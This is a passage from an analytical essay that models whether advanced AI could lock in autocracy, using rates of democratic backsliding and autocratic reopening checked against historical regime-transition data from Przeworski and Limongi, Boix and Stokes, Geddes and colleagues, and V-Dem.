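The other way to get a substantial mix is for the backsliding rate to fall too. In his essays, Amodei gives reasons both to expect this and to doubt it. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he discussed both the danger that authoritarian governments would use AI to repress people in ways that would be extremely hard to overthrow and how AI might improve and reinvigorate democracy. In January 2026 he wrote that autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda and AI strategists "structurally tend to favor autocracies". By June he was arguing that, if democracies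 acted quickly, AI could help give people "more robust and durable guarantees of liberty" than they have ever had.

The June essay proposes that autonomous weapons answer to courts and legislatures as well as commanders, perhaps by giving judges an off switch. It also proposes that Congress ban the use of these weapons inside the country and stop agencies from buying citizens' personal data in bulk for surveillance. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's. Amodei thinks autocracies would be so hard to overthrow because their populations would have no powerful AI of their own, and this right would address that weakness. An open society could choose to grant it, while an autocracy would have strong reasons to refuse.

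But the same technology that protects an open society from foreign enemies makes a domestic takeover easier. Amodei compares armed democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it. He also stresses that legislatures move much more slowly than AI. A government that wanted to seize power could oppose his proposed protections before they became law or ignore them afterwards.

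Other writers expect AI to weaken open societies. Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which AGI concentrates the world economy so much that democratic and egalitarian institutions break down. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* argues that AI undermines the large, independent civil society that democracies need to hold leaders to account. In an *Atlantic* essay quoted by Democracy Digest, Harari says democracies usually outperformed dictatorships in the late twentieth century because they processed information better, and he fears AI will change this balance. His warning about algorithmic takeover is compatible with that fear, since AI could make a dictatorship both more efficient and easier to capture.

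Farrell and colleagues are less gloomy about democracies. They expect AI to increase disinformation and perhaps polarization, but they cite research suggesting that the people whom recommendation algorithms lead to extreme videos were mostly looking for them already. They also think democracies can correct errors that autocracies cannot see. But they were writing in 2022 about systems that rank videos and target advertisements, and they said little about the personal AI companions that worry Amodei, which might study someone for years and gradually shape all their opinions.

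The table shows why this dispute matters as much as the one about collapse. It starts with both rates at 0.5% a year and then varies them. The rates are illustrations, not estimates.

| Effect of AI | Backsliding rate | Reopening rate | Long-run autocratic share | Settling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.5% | 50% | 100 years |
| Secures autocracies only | 0.5% | 0.01% | 98% | 196 years |
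| Secures autocracies, weakens open societies | 1% | 0.01% | 99% | 99 years |
| Secures autocracies, helps open societies less | 0.1% | 0.01% | 91% | 909 years |
| Secures both equally | 0.01% | 0.01% | 50% | 5,000 years |

Once AI has made autocracies very secure, weakening open societies further hardly changes the long-run share of autocracies. Protecting open societies can change it a great deal, but only if they get nearly as much protection as autocracies do. In the fourth row, AI makes open societies five times safer and autocracies fifty times safer, and the world still ends up 91% autocratic.

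The last row has the same long-run share as the first, but countries would hardly ever change regime, so the mix would mostly reflect how things stood when the technology arrived. A world that started 70% autocratic would still be about 68% autocratic after 500 years. If AI pushed both rates to zero, the starting mix would last forever. A lasting mix therefore doesn't require a floor under either rate. It can also arise if both kinds of regime are secure enough, although people born in the autocracies would then have no prospect of seeing them open.

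Amodei hopes that the whole world will eventually join the democratic coalition, so he is not arguing for a mix. He says autocracy might become as unworkable after powerful AI as feudalism did after the industrial revolution. If that happened and AI also made open societies permanently secure, autocracies would turn into open societies and not turn back.

### Why "nothing lasts forever" is too weak

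It is easy to argue that no autocracy would dominate forever. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that even a power that dominated Earth's civilization for a very long time would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue here". He may well be right, but a billion years of autocracy would hardly count as a mix with open societies.

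Much higher floors can be nearly as useless. Suppose there are 200 countries, with a backsliding rate of 0.5% a year and a reopening rate of one in a million a year. An autocracy would open up somewhere about once every 5,000 years, and the new open society would last 200 years on average. About 96% of the time, there would be no open society anywhere. The theorem would still hold and no regime would be final, but the ratchet's defenders would be right about almost everything that mattered to people alive at the time.

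Defenders of a lasting mix need the stronger premise that autocracies reopen often enough to offset backsliding. To keep at least a quarter of countries open in the long run, the reopening rate has to be at least a third of the backsliding rate. If 0.5% of open societies backslide each year, each autocracy would have to open up about once every 600 years on average. If only one collapse in ten led to an open society, each would have to collapse about once every 60 years. Someone could believe that all regimes eventually fall and still doubt that AI-enforced ones would fall that often.

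A collapse rate that stays above zero but keeps shrinking also does not guarantee that a regime will eventually collapse. And collapse has to come before the regime makes any choice that its successors cannot undo. On the other side, MacAskill writes in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* that he is "not very confident" that AGI-enforced institutions and his other sources of persistence will appear, but he thinks them likely enough to be worth preparing for.

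A lasting mix would be hardest to sustain in a world with few or no open societies left. No democratic coalition could defeat or undermine an autocracy, and autocratic elites would have no freer country to envy. Autocracies would have to open from within, for instance because a successor chose to reform or because deadlocked factions agreed to share power. A substantial mix therefore requires either that autocracies still open often without foreign help, or that open societies are secure enough never to become so rare.

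## How small the collapse chance must be, and over what period

If defenders of the ratchet argument concede that autocracies keep some fixed chance of reopening, they can no longer claim that a fully autocratic world would last forever, but they could still defend most of what made the conclusion alarming. They might say that nearly all countries would be autocratic on average, that all countries would be autocratic at once most of the time, or that a fully autocratic world would last a very long time. These similar-sounding claims require reopening rates that differ by a factor of up to nearly 100,000.

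### Three weaker versions of the ratchet's conclusion

Suppose 200 countries do not affect one another, and open societies become autocracies at a rate of 0.5% a year. Both numbers are only illustrative. The reopening rates that matter here are tiny, so it helps to count in country-years. A country-year is one country observed for one year, so 200 countries go through 200 country-years each year.

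For at least 99% of countries to be autocratic on average, the long-run share, b/(b + r), must be at least 0.99. That requires r to be at most b/99, which is about 0.005% a year, or one reopening per 20,000 country-years. Such a world would have about two open societies at a time, and a new one would appear about once a century. The 99% cutoff is arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. A 90% cutoff would allow one reopening per 1,800 country-years, while a 99.9% cutoff would allow only one per 200,000.

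Even with 99% of countries autocratic on average, there would be an open society somewhere about 87% of the time. Total absorption, in which every country is autocratic at once, is a stronger claim. Each country is autocratic for a fraction b/(b + r) of the time. Since the countries are independent, the fraction of the time when all N of them are autocratic is that number raised to the power N. For this to be at least half:

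(b/(b + r))^N ≥ 1/2, which gives r ≤ b(2^(1/N) − 1).

With 200 countries, r can be at most 0.0017% a year, or one reopening per 58,000 country-years. Even at that rate, a fully autocratic world would last an average of 1/(Nr), or about 290 years, before one of its countries reopened. Periods with at least one open society would also average 290 years, so the world would alternate between the two. Only about 3% of the fully autocratic periods would last a thousand years.

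A defender who wants a fully autocratic world to last must therefore set a period, T, and ask for a high chance that no country reopens during it. The chance that none of N countries reopens in T years is (1 − r)^(NT), which is very close to e^(−NrT) when r is small. This is at least 90% if NrT is no more than 0.105, so:

r ≤ 0.105/(NT).

The limit for 200 countries is about 5 in 10 million a year over a thousand years, and about 5 in 10 billion a year over a million years. The table compares these limits with those for a single regime that rules the whole world (N = 1).

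| Claim | Highest reopening rate | Country-years per reopening | Average wait for a reopening once all are autocratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 99% autocratic on average | b/99 | 20,000 | 100 years |
| All autocratic at least half the time | b(2^(1/N) − 1) | 58,000 | 290 years |
| 90% chance of no reopening for 1,000 years | 0.105/(NT) | 1.9 million | 9,500 years |
| The same for 1 million years | 0.105/(NT) | 1.9 billion | 9.5 million years |
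| One world regime, 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years | 0.105/T | 9,500 | 9,500 years |
| One world regime, 90% chance of lasting 1 million years | 0.105/T | 9.5 million | 9.5 million years |

A world regime can be much less durable than each of 200 separate autocracies and still keep the world fully autocratic for as long, because only one regime could fail each year instead of 200. It could have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years even if it were about twice as likely to reopen in any year as each country in the 99% case. So although the ratchet argument doesn't require world conquest, its fully autocratic world would last as long as a conqueror's only if the regimes were far more durable.

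The comparison is unfair to the ratchet's defenders in one respect. When a world regime reopens, the whole world is open, but when one of 200 autocracies reopens, the other 199 remain, and the new open society lasts 200 years on average before it falls. If the collapse chance were at the limit for a thousand years, at least one open society would exist only about 2% of the time. Unbroken periods of autocracy would average 9,500 years rather than a million, but that difference would probably matter little to someone living in that world.

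Of the earlier examples, a reopening rate of 0.01%, which made 98% of the world autocratic, is too high for any of the claims. A rate of one in a million passes the 99% test and allows total absorption most of the time, but a fully autocratic world would have only an 82% chance of lasting a thousand years without a reopening. If the guesses in *Until the stars burn out* were reopening rates for governments, the highest, one in 100,000 a year, would still allow total absorption about two-thirds of the time. The lowest, one in a trillion, would give a fully autocratic world a more than 99.9% chance of lasting a million years. We therefore can't use the guesses to estimate how long such a world would last.

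### From reopening to collapse

These are limits on reopening, so autocratic regimes could collapse more often if most collapses led to another autocracy. If one collapse in ten led to an open society, each limit on collapse would be ten times higher. Each regime could then fall about once every 2,000 years with the world still averaging 99% autocratic. For total absorption half the time, each could fall once every 5,800 years. For a 90% chance of an unbroken thousand years of total absorption, each could fall once every 190,000 years.

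Autocracy could also dominate if its regimes were quite fragile, provided that new autocracies nearly always replaced them. Suppose each regime fell once a century on average. At least 99% of countries would still be autocratic in the long run if no more than about one collapse in 200 led to an open society. For all countries to be autocratic at the same time, half the time, the figure would have to be about one in 580. For all of them to stay autocratic for an unbroken thousand years, it would have to be about one in 19,000. An army of machines loyal to the ruler might prevent a collapse, but to produce these odds after one, it would have to be extraordinarily reliable at choosing another autocrat to serve.

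### What the size of each rate changes

The limits on the chance of reopening, for an average of 99% and for total absorption half the time, are both fixed multiples of the backsliding rate, b. If AI made open societies ten times less likely to backslide, cutting b to 0.05%, autocracies would also have to become ten times less likely to reopen to meet either test. The limits would then be one reopening per 200,000 country-years for the 99% average and one per 580,000 for total absorption half the time. If b rose to 5%, they would be one per 2,000 and one per 5,800.

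The limit for an unbroken period does not depend on b, because it starts from a world in which every country is already autocratic and no open society is left to fall. For a given number of countries, only the reopening rate, r, and the length of the period matter. Protecting open societies could therefore prevent such a period but not shorten it once it had begun. If b were one in a million and r were 5 in 10 million, about two-thirds of countries would be autocratic in the long run. All 200 would almost never be autocratic at the same time, even though r would be low enough for a fully autocratic world to last a thousand years.

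Which claim is harder to meet therefore depends on b. When b is 0.5%, total absorption half the time is much easier to achieve than a thousand unbroken years of it. When b is below about 0.015%, total absorption half the time is harder, because open societies would be so durable that a single reopening could keep the world mixed for many thousands of years.

Cutting both rates by the same factor doesn't change the long-run share but slows the approach to it. The table compares two worlds that both end up 99% autocratic. In the faster one, b is 0.5% and r is b/99. In the slower one, both rates are a tenth as large. Each world starts with either 20% or 80% of its countries autocratic.

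| Years elapsed | Faster world, from 20% | Faster world, from 80% | Slower world, from 20% | Slower world, from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51% | 88% | 24% | 81% |
| 500 | 93% | 97% | 38% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 99% | 51% | 88% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 99% | 93% | 97% |

After 500 years, the faster world's mix of regimes would depend very little on its starting mix, while the slower world's would still clearly reflect it. The slower world would take about 2,000 years to settle instead of 200, and a fully autocratic period there would last about 990 years on average instead of 99. So a technology that made every regime more durable would prolong both the present mix and any later period of total autocracy.

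The philosopher Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* helps show why both rates matter. For a change made today to still make a difference in the far future, Tarsney requires that the state it brings about and the state that would otherwise have existed both have a low chance of ending in any given period. In his model, outside events occasionally put the world into one state or the other, regardless of which it was in before. The first such event wipes out the effect of the original change.

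Even if autocracies never reopen, early choices are permanently important only if open societies can also become very secure, or if someone uses the extra time to do something that lasts. Neither side of the debate seems to stress this. If reformers save an open society from a coup but the country still has a 0.5% chance of falling each year, it will last another 200 years on average and then become an autocracy anyway. The chance that the rescue still makes a difference to its regime after a thousand years is under 1%.

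### How long total absorption takes

Even if autocracies never reopened, total absorption would not come quickly. Open societies would then be like the channels in an engineered system that has several backups but nobody to repair them. MathPages' *Infinite Parallel Redundancy* calculates how long such a system lasts by adding the average waits between one failure and the next.

With 200 open societies and a 0.5% backsliding rate, one falls each year on average, so the average wait for the first is a year. When 100 are left, the wait for the next is two years. When only one is left, it is 200 years. The total is:

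(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)/b, or about 1,180 years for N = 200.

The last few countries account for much of this time. The number of open societies falls from 200 to 100 in about 140 years and to ten in about 590, and the last ten take about another 590 years to fall. The chance that all 200 have fallen is negligible after 500 years, about 26% after a thousand and about 99% after two thousand.

MathPages points out that the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so a system with infinitely many backup channels would never fail completely, even if each channel lasted only an hour on average. This doesn't help a finite world, because the sum grows very slowly. Doubling the number of open societies adds only about 140 years to the time until the last one falls. A million independent open societies, perhaps scattered across space, would last about 2,900 years, less than two and a half times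 as long as 200 societies would. Halving the backsliding rate would help far more, because it would double the whole period.

If autocracies had a small chance of reopening, every country would still be autocratic at some point, usually after a somewhat longer wait, but only until one of them reopened. These figures would then measure the wait for a temporary state instead of a permanent one. A prediction that every country will be autocratic on some day in the next few thousand years might well be right even if the ratchet argument is wrong.

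### How far a low rate goes

Small yearly chances are hard to judge by intuition. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, which put the chance of human extinction at 0.1% a year. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century and less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000 years. An autocracy with a 0.1% chance of reopening each year has the same odds of lasting, so whether it counts as permanent depends on the period considered.

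The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that people who think about extinction often discuss the cumulative risk over an enormous period, although people can mostly affect only the risk in the next few centuries. A modest-sounding claim about the whole period can imply an extreme claim about each century. He calculates that for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving another billion years, the risk of extinction would have to be below about two in a million per century.

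Thorstad models only extinction, not catastrophes that people survive, but the same arithmetic applies here. A defender of the ratchet might cautiously claim only a 10% chance that a fully autocratic world of 200 countries would last a million years without a reopening. At a constant rate, even that requires no more than about one reopening per 87 million country-years. A chance of one in 100 million would still require no more than about one per 11 million. Lowering the claimed chance therefore relaxes the limit surprisingly little, while shortening the period relaxes it in direct proportion.

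Natural threats to the human species give a sense of how small such rates are. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimate the risk from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, our species would have had only about a one in a million chance of surviving that long. They conclude that the true annual rate is almost certainly lower than this and probably below 1 in 87,000. It is probably below 1 in 870,000 if they count from the appearance of the genus *Homo* about two million years ago.

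For a fully autocratic world to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, the yearly chance of any country reopening would have to be about 1 in 9.5 million. That is about a tenth of the lowest of these upper bounds on the yearly chance of natural extinction. The comparison is rough, because natural extinction may be much rarer than the bounds. The bounds also exclude nuclear war, engineered diseases and other human-made dangers, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress, while political upheaval is caused almost entirely by people. Still, no one has shown that our species' risk from asteroids and volcanoes is as low as the risk a regime this durable could face from its own subjects, officials and successors.

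The same method shows how little the regime's own record could prove. Suppose observers wanted to rule out every reopening rate too high for a 90% chance of lasting T years, and counted a rate as ruled out if it gave the observed record no more than a 10% chance. They would need to see about 22T years without a reopening, or about 22,000 years to be confident of the next thousand. Anyone who predicts lock-in cannot rely on such a record, and has to base their confidence on an understanding of how the regime works and why its possible causes of failure are so unlikely.

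Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that their formula also works when the risk varies, as long as one uses its average over the period. The same is true of the limit for an unbroken period. This makes the ratchet harder to defend, because a 90% chance of success allows a total risk of only 10%. One disputed succession or badly tested new AI system with a 10% chance of reopening some country would reach that limit, even if the rest of the thousand or million years carried no risk.

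### A century, a thousand years and a million

The choice of period can decide which side looks right, even when everyone agrees about the rates. The table's middle columns describe a world that starts half autocratic, with 100 open societies, a 0.5% backsliding rate and no reopening. The last column gives the highest reopening rate at which a fully autocratic world would have a 90% chance of staying that way for the whole period.

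| Period | Autocratic share at the end | Chance that every country has fallen | Highest reopening rate for an unbroken period |
|---|---|---|---|
| A century | 70% | Effectively zero | 1 per 190,000 country-years |
| A thousand years | 99.7% | 51% | 1 per 1.9 million country-years |
| A million years | 100% | Effectively certain | 1 per 1.9 billion country-years |

Over a century, the world stays mixed even if every autocracy is permanent, because most open societies have not had time to fall. This gives only limited support to those who expect a stable mix. For total absorption to be as likely as not within a century, each open society would need about a 5% chance of falling every year, which means lasting only 20 years on average. Anyone who expects the ratchet to finish in that time must therefore assume a much higher backsliding rate, or some way for autocracies to bring down their neighbours.

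The ratchet argument is strongest over about a thousand years. At a 0.5% annual backsliding rate, almost every open society would fall in that time, and the period is short enough that autocracies would not need to be extremely durable. If autocracies reopened once per 20,000 country-years, a world that started half autocratic would be nearly 99% autocratic after a thousand years. A critic would have to show that autocracies reopen considerably more often than that. The argument's defenders can be right that most people would live under autocracy without making the far more demanding claim that total absorption would last a thousand unbroken years.

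On Econlib, Caplan gave a 5% chance to a totalitarian world government that lasts at least a thousand years. 80,000 Hours describes this as a risk of "perpetual totalitarianism", and considers the risk much lower. But a world regime with a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years has less than a one in 10^45 chance of lasting a million, if its yearly risk of collapse stays the same. Evidence that a regime could last a thousand years would therefore be almost no evidence that it could last forever, unless its yearly risk kept falling.

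Over a million years, constant rates favour the critics, who doubt that total absorption would last. In a fully autocratic world, one reopening per 1.9 million country-years is a low enough rate to be fairly safe for a thousand years, but it would produce about a hundred reopenings in a million years. A defender of permanence would need a reason to think the rate could be a thousand times lower. Forethought suggests that technological maturity would end the upsets that new inventions cause, and that AI able to predict events much better than people can would make rulers less likely to lose control by mistake. Both are reasons to expect a lower rate, but neither shows that it would be a thousand times lower.

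A period of a million years does not in itself favour a higher or lower average share of autocracies. The world could reopen a hundred times in that period and still be almost entirely autocratic in between. If both rates were as low as one in 100 million a year, the starting mix would hardly change even over a million years.

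## What past regime changes say about the two rates

The rates used so far are illustrations, and the historical ones are much higher. Between 1950 and 1990, about 2% of autocracies became democracies each year, and about 2.4% of democracies became autocracies. At those rates, neither kind of regime comes close to taking over the world, and the starting mix has little effect after a couple of generations. AI-enforced autocracies might behave quite differently, but the rates would have to change a great deal for autocracy to take over.

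### Counting transitions from 1950 to 1990

The best-known estimate comes from *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi 1997). They classed 135 countries as democracies or dictatorships for each year from 1950, or from independence if later, until 1990. A democracy had to choose its chief executive and legislature through elections that the opposition had some chance of winning. They counted a country as a dictatorship if its government had stayed in office for more than two terms and never lost an election. They left out six countries that got at least half their income from oil.

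They then treated regime change as a Markov chain, and in the fuller version they let the rates depend on income. The basic estimates are simple fractions:

- Autocracies became democracies 49 times in 2,380 country-years, so r = 49/2,380, or 2.06% a year.
- Democracies became autocracies 39 times in 1,611 country-years, so b = 39/1,611, or 2.42% a year.

The stationary share of autocracies is therefore 2.42/(2.42 + 2.06), or 54%, and the settling time is about 22 years. Przeworski and Limongi derive the same formula in an appendix, and also work through the reverse of the ratchet, in which democracies never fall.

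They use the constant-rate model to warn against crediting a democratic transition to whatever preceded it. Taiwan was poor in 1961, grew rapidly, and held its first contested presidential election in the mid-1990s, which looks like a case of wealth bringing democracy. But if its dictatorship had faced a 2% yearly chance of falling for unrelated reasons, it would have had about a 50% chance of falling by 1995 anyway. The same caution applies to autocracies that survive. At 2% a year, about one autocracy in five would last 76 years, the age of the People's Republic of China at the end of 2025. We should therefore expect a few very old autocracies even if none of them had found a way to make itself permanent.

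### What income does to the rates

The averages hide large differences between rich and poor countries. The table groups Przeworski and Limongi's counts by income per head, in 1985 dollars adjusted for local prices. In 1990, that figure was $995 in Nigeria, $4,094 in Czechoslovakia and $9,576 in Spain.

| Income per head | Backsliding rate | Reopening rate | Implied autocratic share |
|---|---|---|---|
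| Up to $1,000 | 12.5% | 0.7% | 95% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 5.7% | 2.5% | 70% |
| $2,001–4,000 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 61% |
| $4,001–7,000 | 1.2% | 5.6% | 17% |
| Over $7,000 | 0% | 3.3% | 0% |

No democracy fell in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina's in 1975, $6,055. Przeworski and Limongi concluded that democracies above that level "could expect to last forever". They thought wealth mattered mostly because it helped democracies survive. Dictatorships fell at all levels of income, for many reasons, but the democracies that replaced them lasted in rich countries and often fell in poor ones. Rich democracies therefore accumulated over time, as autocracies do in the ratchet argument.

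Przeworski and Limongi's evidence for "forever" was 736 country-years without a breakdown. A backsliding rate of 0.3% a year would produce a record that clean about one time in ten, so the data could not rule out an average life of around 300 years. Hungary now looks like a counterexample. Its income was $5,650 in 1987 and has since risen well past the threshold. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, V-Dem, 2026) classes it as a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán took office in 2010 and as an autocracy with elections from 2018. Przeworski and Limongi's rules are less clear about such cases, because a government that eventually loses an election and steps down can count as having been democratic all along. Still, the episode suggests that a few hundred country-years of survival are weak evidence of permanence, for democracies or autocracies.

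Boix and Stokes (2003), in *Endogenous Democratization*, dispute the claim that wealth does little to bring dictatorships down. They argue that there were hardly any rich dictatorships left to observe. The "over $7,000" row contains only 30 autocratic country-years, so one transition more or less would change the rate a lot. They imagine a world in 2050 with a single dictatorship left. If it fell that year, the measured rate for countries like it would be 100%, and if it survived, the rate would be zero. They also argue that many countries had already become both rich and democratic before 1950, so a study that starts then misses those transitions.

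When Boix and Stokes extended the data back to 1850, they found that income had a strong effect on democratization before 1925 and a modest one after 1945. Their postwar estimate of how much income weakened dictatorships roughly doubled when they excluded countries under Soviet control, which suggests that Soviet power sustained regimes that might otherwise have democratized.

Epstein and O'Halloran, in *Democratic Transitions*, also defend the older view that development encourages democracy. They add a middle category, partial democracy, and find that the countries in it are among the most important and least understood. But the association between development and democracy may not be causal. When *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* controls for lasting differences between countries, such as those left by their early history, income predicts neither moves to democracy nor moves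 away from it. The raw link between income and regime type has also weakened. According to *Democracy, Development and the International System*, income alone correctly predicts a country's regime type in a given year 91% of the time before the First World War, 85% between the wars and 76% after 1945.

The dispute matters here because advanced AI might make many countries much richer. If wealth itself protects democracies, that growth would lower the backsliding rate, and on Boix and Stokes's account it might raise the reopening rate too. But one mechanism that Przeworski and Limongi describe, and doubt, is that a complex economy is hard to run by command because it needs its workers' willing cooperation. An economy run by machines would not need that cooperation. It might be more like the economy of an oil state, and Przeworski and Limongi left those rich countries out. Boix and Stokes suggest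 that such countries can stay autocratic because their wealth is tied to assets that cannot be moved abroad. The historical effect of income is therefore a poor guide to the effect of income from AI.

### Different periods, different long-run shares

Boix and Stokes publish enough detail to calculate both rates for three periods. Their model scores each country by its regime, income and period, then converts the score to a probability using the normal curve. For an autocracy with an income of $2,000 after 1945, the score for becoming a democracy is −2.445 + 0.418 + (0.022 × 2) = −1.983. About 2.4% of a normal distribution lies below that score, so the reopening rate is 2.4% a year. The other rates in the table use the same method and the same $2,000 income.

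| Period | Backsliding rate | Reopening rate | Implied autocratic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–1924 | 0.35% | 1.2% | 0.35/(0.35 + 1.2) = 23% |
| 1925–1944 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 5.0/(5.0 + 1.0) = 83% |
| 1945–1990 | 5.2% | 2.4% | 5.2/(5.2 + 2.4) = 69% |

Transitions were rare, so these figures have wide margins of error, especially in the early period. The implied autocratic share in that period also depends heavily on income, falling from 96% at $1,000 to under 1% at $3,000. Even so, the backsliding rate rose about fourteenfold around 1925, while the reopening rate hardly changed. The number of democracies peaked at 28 in 1924 and had fallen by more than half by the end of the Second World War. Someone who used the record up to 1924 to forecast the next twenty years would have wrongly expected most countries at that income to be democracies.

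Rates also differed between countries within a single period. In Przeworski and Limongi's data, countries already independent in 1950 had a backsliding rate of 2.0% and a reopening rate of 3.6%, which implies that 36% would be autocratic in the long run. For countries that became independent later, the rates were 4.6% and 0.6%, implying 89%. So even without AI, autocracies in a large group of countries reopened less than once per 170 country-years.

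The longest series supports the same conclusion. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* covers more than 2,000 regimes in 197 countries and other political units between 1789 and 2016, and finds that the frequency of breakdown rose and fell in cycles. Cycles are less of a problem for the two-rate model than a steady trend would be. If the rates swing around fixed averages, the autocratic share will swing too, but it will still have a long-run average. The ratchet argument requires the reopening rate to fall towards zero and stay there, which has no precedent in two centuries of regime change. That is weaker evidence against the argument than it seems, because no ruler in that period had a technology that could replace the people on whom rulers depend.

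### How often another autocracy follows

Przeworski and Limongi count only moves between autocracy and democracy, so they record Iran as one unbroken dictatorship even though the ayatollahs replaced the Shah in 1979. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, count changes from one autocracy to another. They define a regime by the rules, formal or informal, that decide which group leaders come from and who influences policy. By this definition, Iran's revolution ended one regime and began another. When Hosni Mubarak succeeded the assassinated Anwar Sadat in Egypt, the regime continued because the same group stayed in charge.

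They identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people. The median regime lasted 14 years. If the yearly risk were constant, a median of 14 years would mean a collapse rate of about 5%. Fewer than half of the collapses led to democracy. Multiplying the two gives the reopening rate:

5% × just under 1/2 = a little under 2.5% a year.

This is close to the 2.06% that Przeworski and Limongi found using different definitions and a shorter period. Autocratic regimes have therefore fallen much more often than countries have left autocracy. For example, Bolivia had three military-led regimes between 1964 and 1979 with no democracy in between, according to Geddes and colleagues.

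Whether a collapse leads to democracy depends a great deal on how it happens. When force or the threat of it ended a regime, through a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion, fewer than one collapse in five led to democracy. When the regime lost an election or its own insiders changed the rules, nearly three in four did. Just under half of all collapses led to democracy, so the two kinds must have been about equally common. Each year, then, about 0.5% of autocracies became democracies after a forced collapse (5% × 1/2 × 1/5), and about 1.9% became democracies after a collapse without force (5% × 1/2 × 3/4). Roughly four in five transitions to democracy therefore happened without force.

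Past openings complicate the case for lock-in. Loyal AI soldiers and police would be most useful against coups and uprisings, but stopping every forced collapse would have removed only about a fifth of those openings. In that case, with backsliding at its 1950–90 rate, the long-run autocratic share would be around 56%. Stopping only the unforced openings instead would have raised it to about 83%. For autocracy to become nearly permanent, AI would have to keep rulers from calling elections they might lose and from negotiating their exit from power.

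Rulers often negotiate because they fear what will happen if they refuse. A ruler with a reliable machine army would have less to fear, and so might be less willing to negotiate. Geddes and colleagues caution that their comparison does not show that force itself prevents democracy, because the same conditions might produce both violence and a new dictatorship.

Reopening rates also vary by type of regime. About 13% of military regimes failed each year, and democracy was more likely than another autocracy to follow. Only about 2% of monarchies failed each year, and democracy followed in just one of the eight countries where an autocratic monarchy ended. That implies a reopening rate of around 0.25% a year, although eight countries are too few for a reliable estimate. Rulers who concentrated power in their own hands were the least likely to give way to democracy. They also had the most to lose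 by leaving office, since 69% of them faced exile, prison or death afterward, compared with 37% of leaders of dominant-party regimes. An AI-enforced autocracy that served one person might well follow this pattern, with few collapses leading to democracy.

Since the Cold War, democracy has become more likely to follow the collapse of an autocracy. From 1990 to 2010, about two in three collapses of dominant-party regimes led to democracy, as did about half of the collapses of personal dictatorships. This chance can therefore change substantially within a few decades.

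### The count in 2025 and the fate of earlier forecasts

At the end of 2025 the world had 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, by Nord and colleagues' count. Autocracies made up 51% of countries but held 74% of the world's people, because they include several of the largest countries. The classification is uncertain for 21 countries near the dividing line, so the number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105. The previous year's report had already found autocracies in the majority, after their number rose from 88 to 91, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Autocracies outnumber democracies for the first time in 20 years*.

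V-Dem also tracks countries that are becoming more or less democratic, using a method called Episodes of Regime Transformation. The method adds up small yearly changes in a country's score for electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, and records an episode once the total is more than 0.1. In 2025, 44 countries were becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic. Twenty years earlier, the figures were 12 and 27. Twenty-eight of the 44 had been democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those had already become autocracies. Ten of the 18 had started as autocracies, and seven of those had become democracies.

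The 54% and 70% figures apply only to countries where a large change is already under way. They are not yearly rates, since the episodes have lasted for different lengths of time. They also leave out finished episodes, including those in Russia and Türkiye, which ended in stable autocracy.

Changes in the total number of democracies do not reveal the rates either. The number fell from a peak of 95 in 2016 to 87 in 2025, a net loss of about 0.9 a year. With about 91 democracies and 88 autocracies over that time, the rates must satisfy 91b − 88r ≈ 0.9. Many pairs of rates do:

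| Reopening rate | Backsliding rate that fits | Implied autocratic share |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.9% | 59% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 91% |

The same nine years are consistent with either a lasting mix or a world that is nine-tenths autocratic, and telling the two apart requires a count of transitions in each direction. The net loss is also small enough that luck could explain part of it. At the 1950–90 rates, 179 independent countries would go through about 36 transitions in nine years, and the number of democracies would typically rise or fall by about six by chance.

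Enough time has passed since 1990 to test a constant-rate forecast from that year. Przeworski and Limongi counted 81 of 141 countries (57%) as autocratic in 1990, and their average rates would have predicted about 55% for 2025. V-Dem's figure of 51% uses a different classification, but the forecast is well within that figure's margin of uncertainty.

Much of that success was luck. The forecast would have missed the fall in autocracies to a low of 82 in 2004 and the rise that followed. A more careful version, with separate rates for countries that gained independence before and after 1950, would have done worse, predicting about 61%, because the difference between the groups did not last. Ghana, Kenya and Malawi all had military or one-party rule in 1990, and V-Dem counted all three as democracies in 2025.

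The textbook chapter *Markov Processes* argues that, under fairly mild assumptions, the spread of democracy should slow and will probably not reach the whole world. So far that has held up better than the hope that everyone would eventually live in a democracy. But if the rates are constant, the expected share of democracies only moves closer to its long-run value and never overshoots it, so the model cannot explain a lasting reversal unless the rates change.

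Base rates were less accurate for the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia in late 2010. Geddes and colleagues noted that, based on the post-1990 pattern, one would expect democracy to follow two in three collapses of dominant-party regimes and about half of collapses of personal ones, though they warned that violence would lower the odds. By then, regimes had fallen in Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen, and Syria's followed in December 2024. Without an adjustment for violence, the rates imply about three democracies among the five. V-Dem classed all five countries as autocracies at the end of 2025. Tunisia had been a democracy for some years, and Libya for about one, so part of the error came from backsliding soon after an opening. A reopening rate counts even short-lived openings as successes.

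### How large a change AI would have to make

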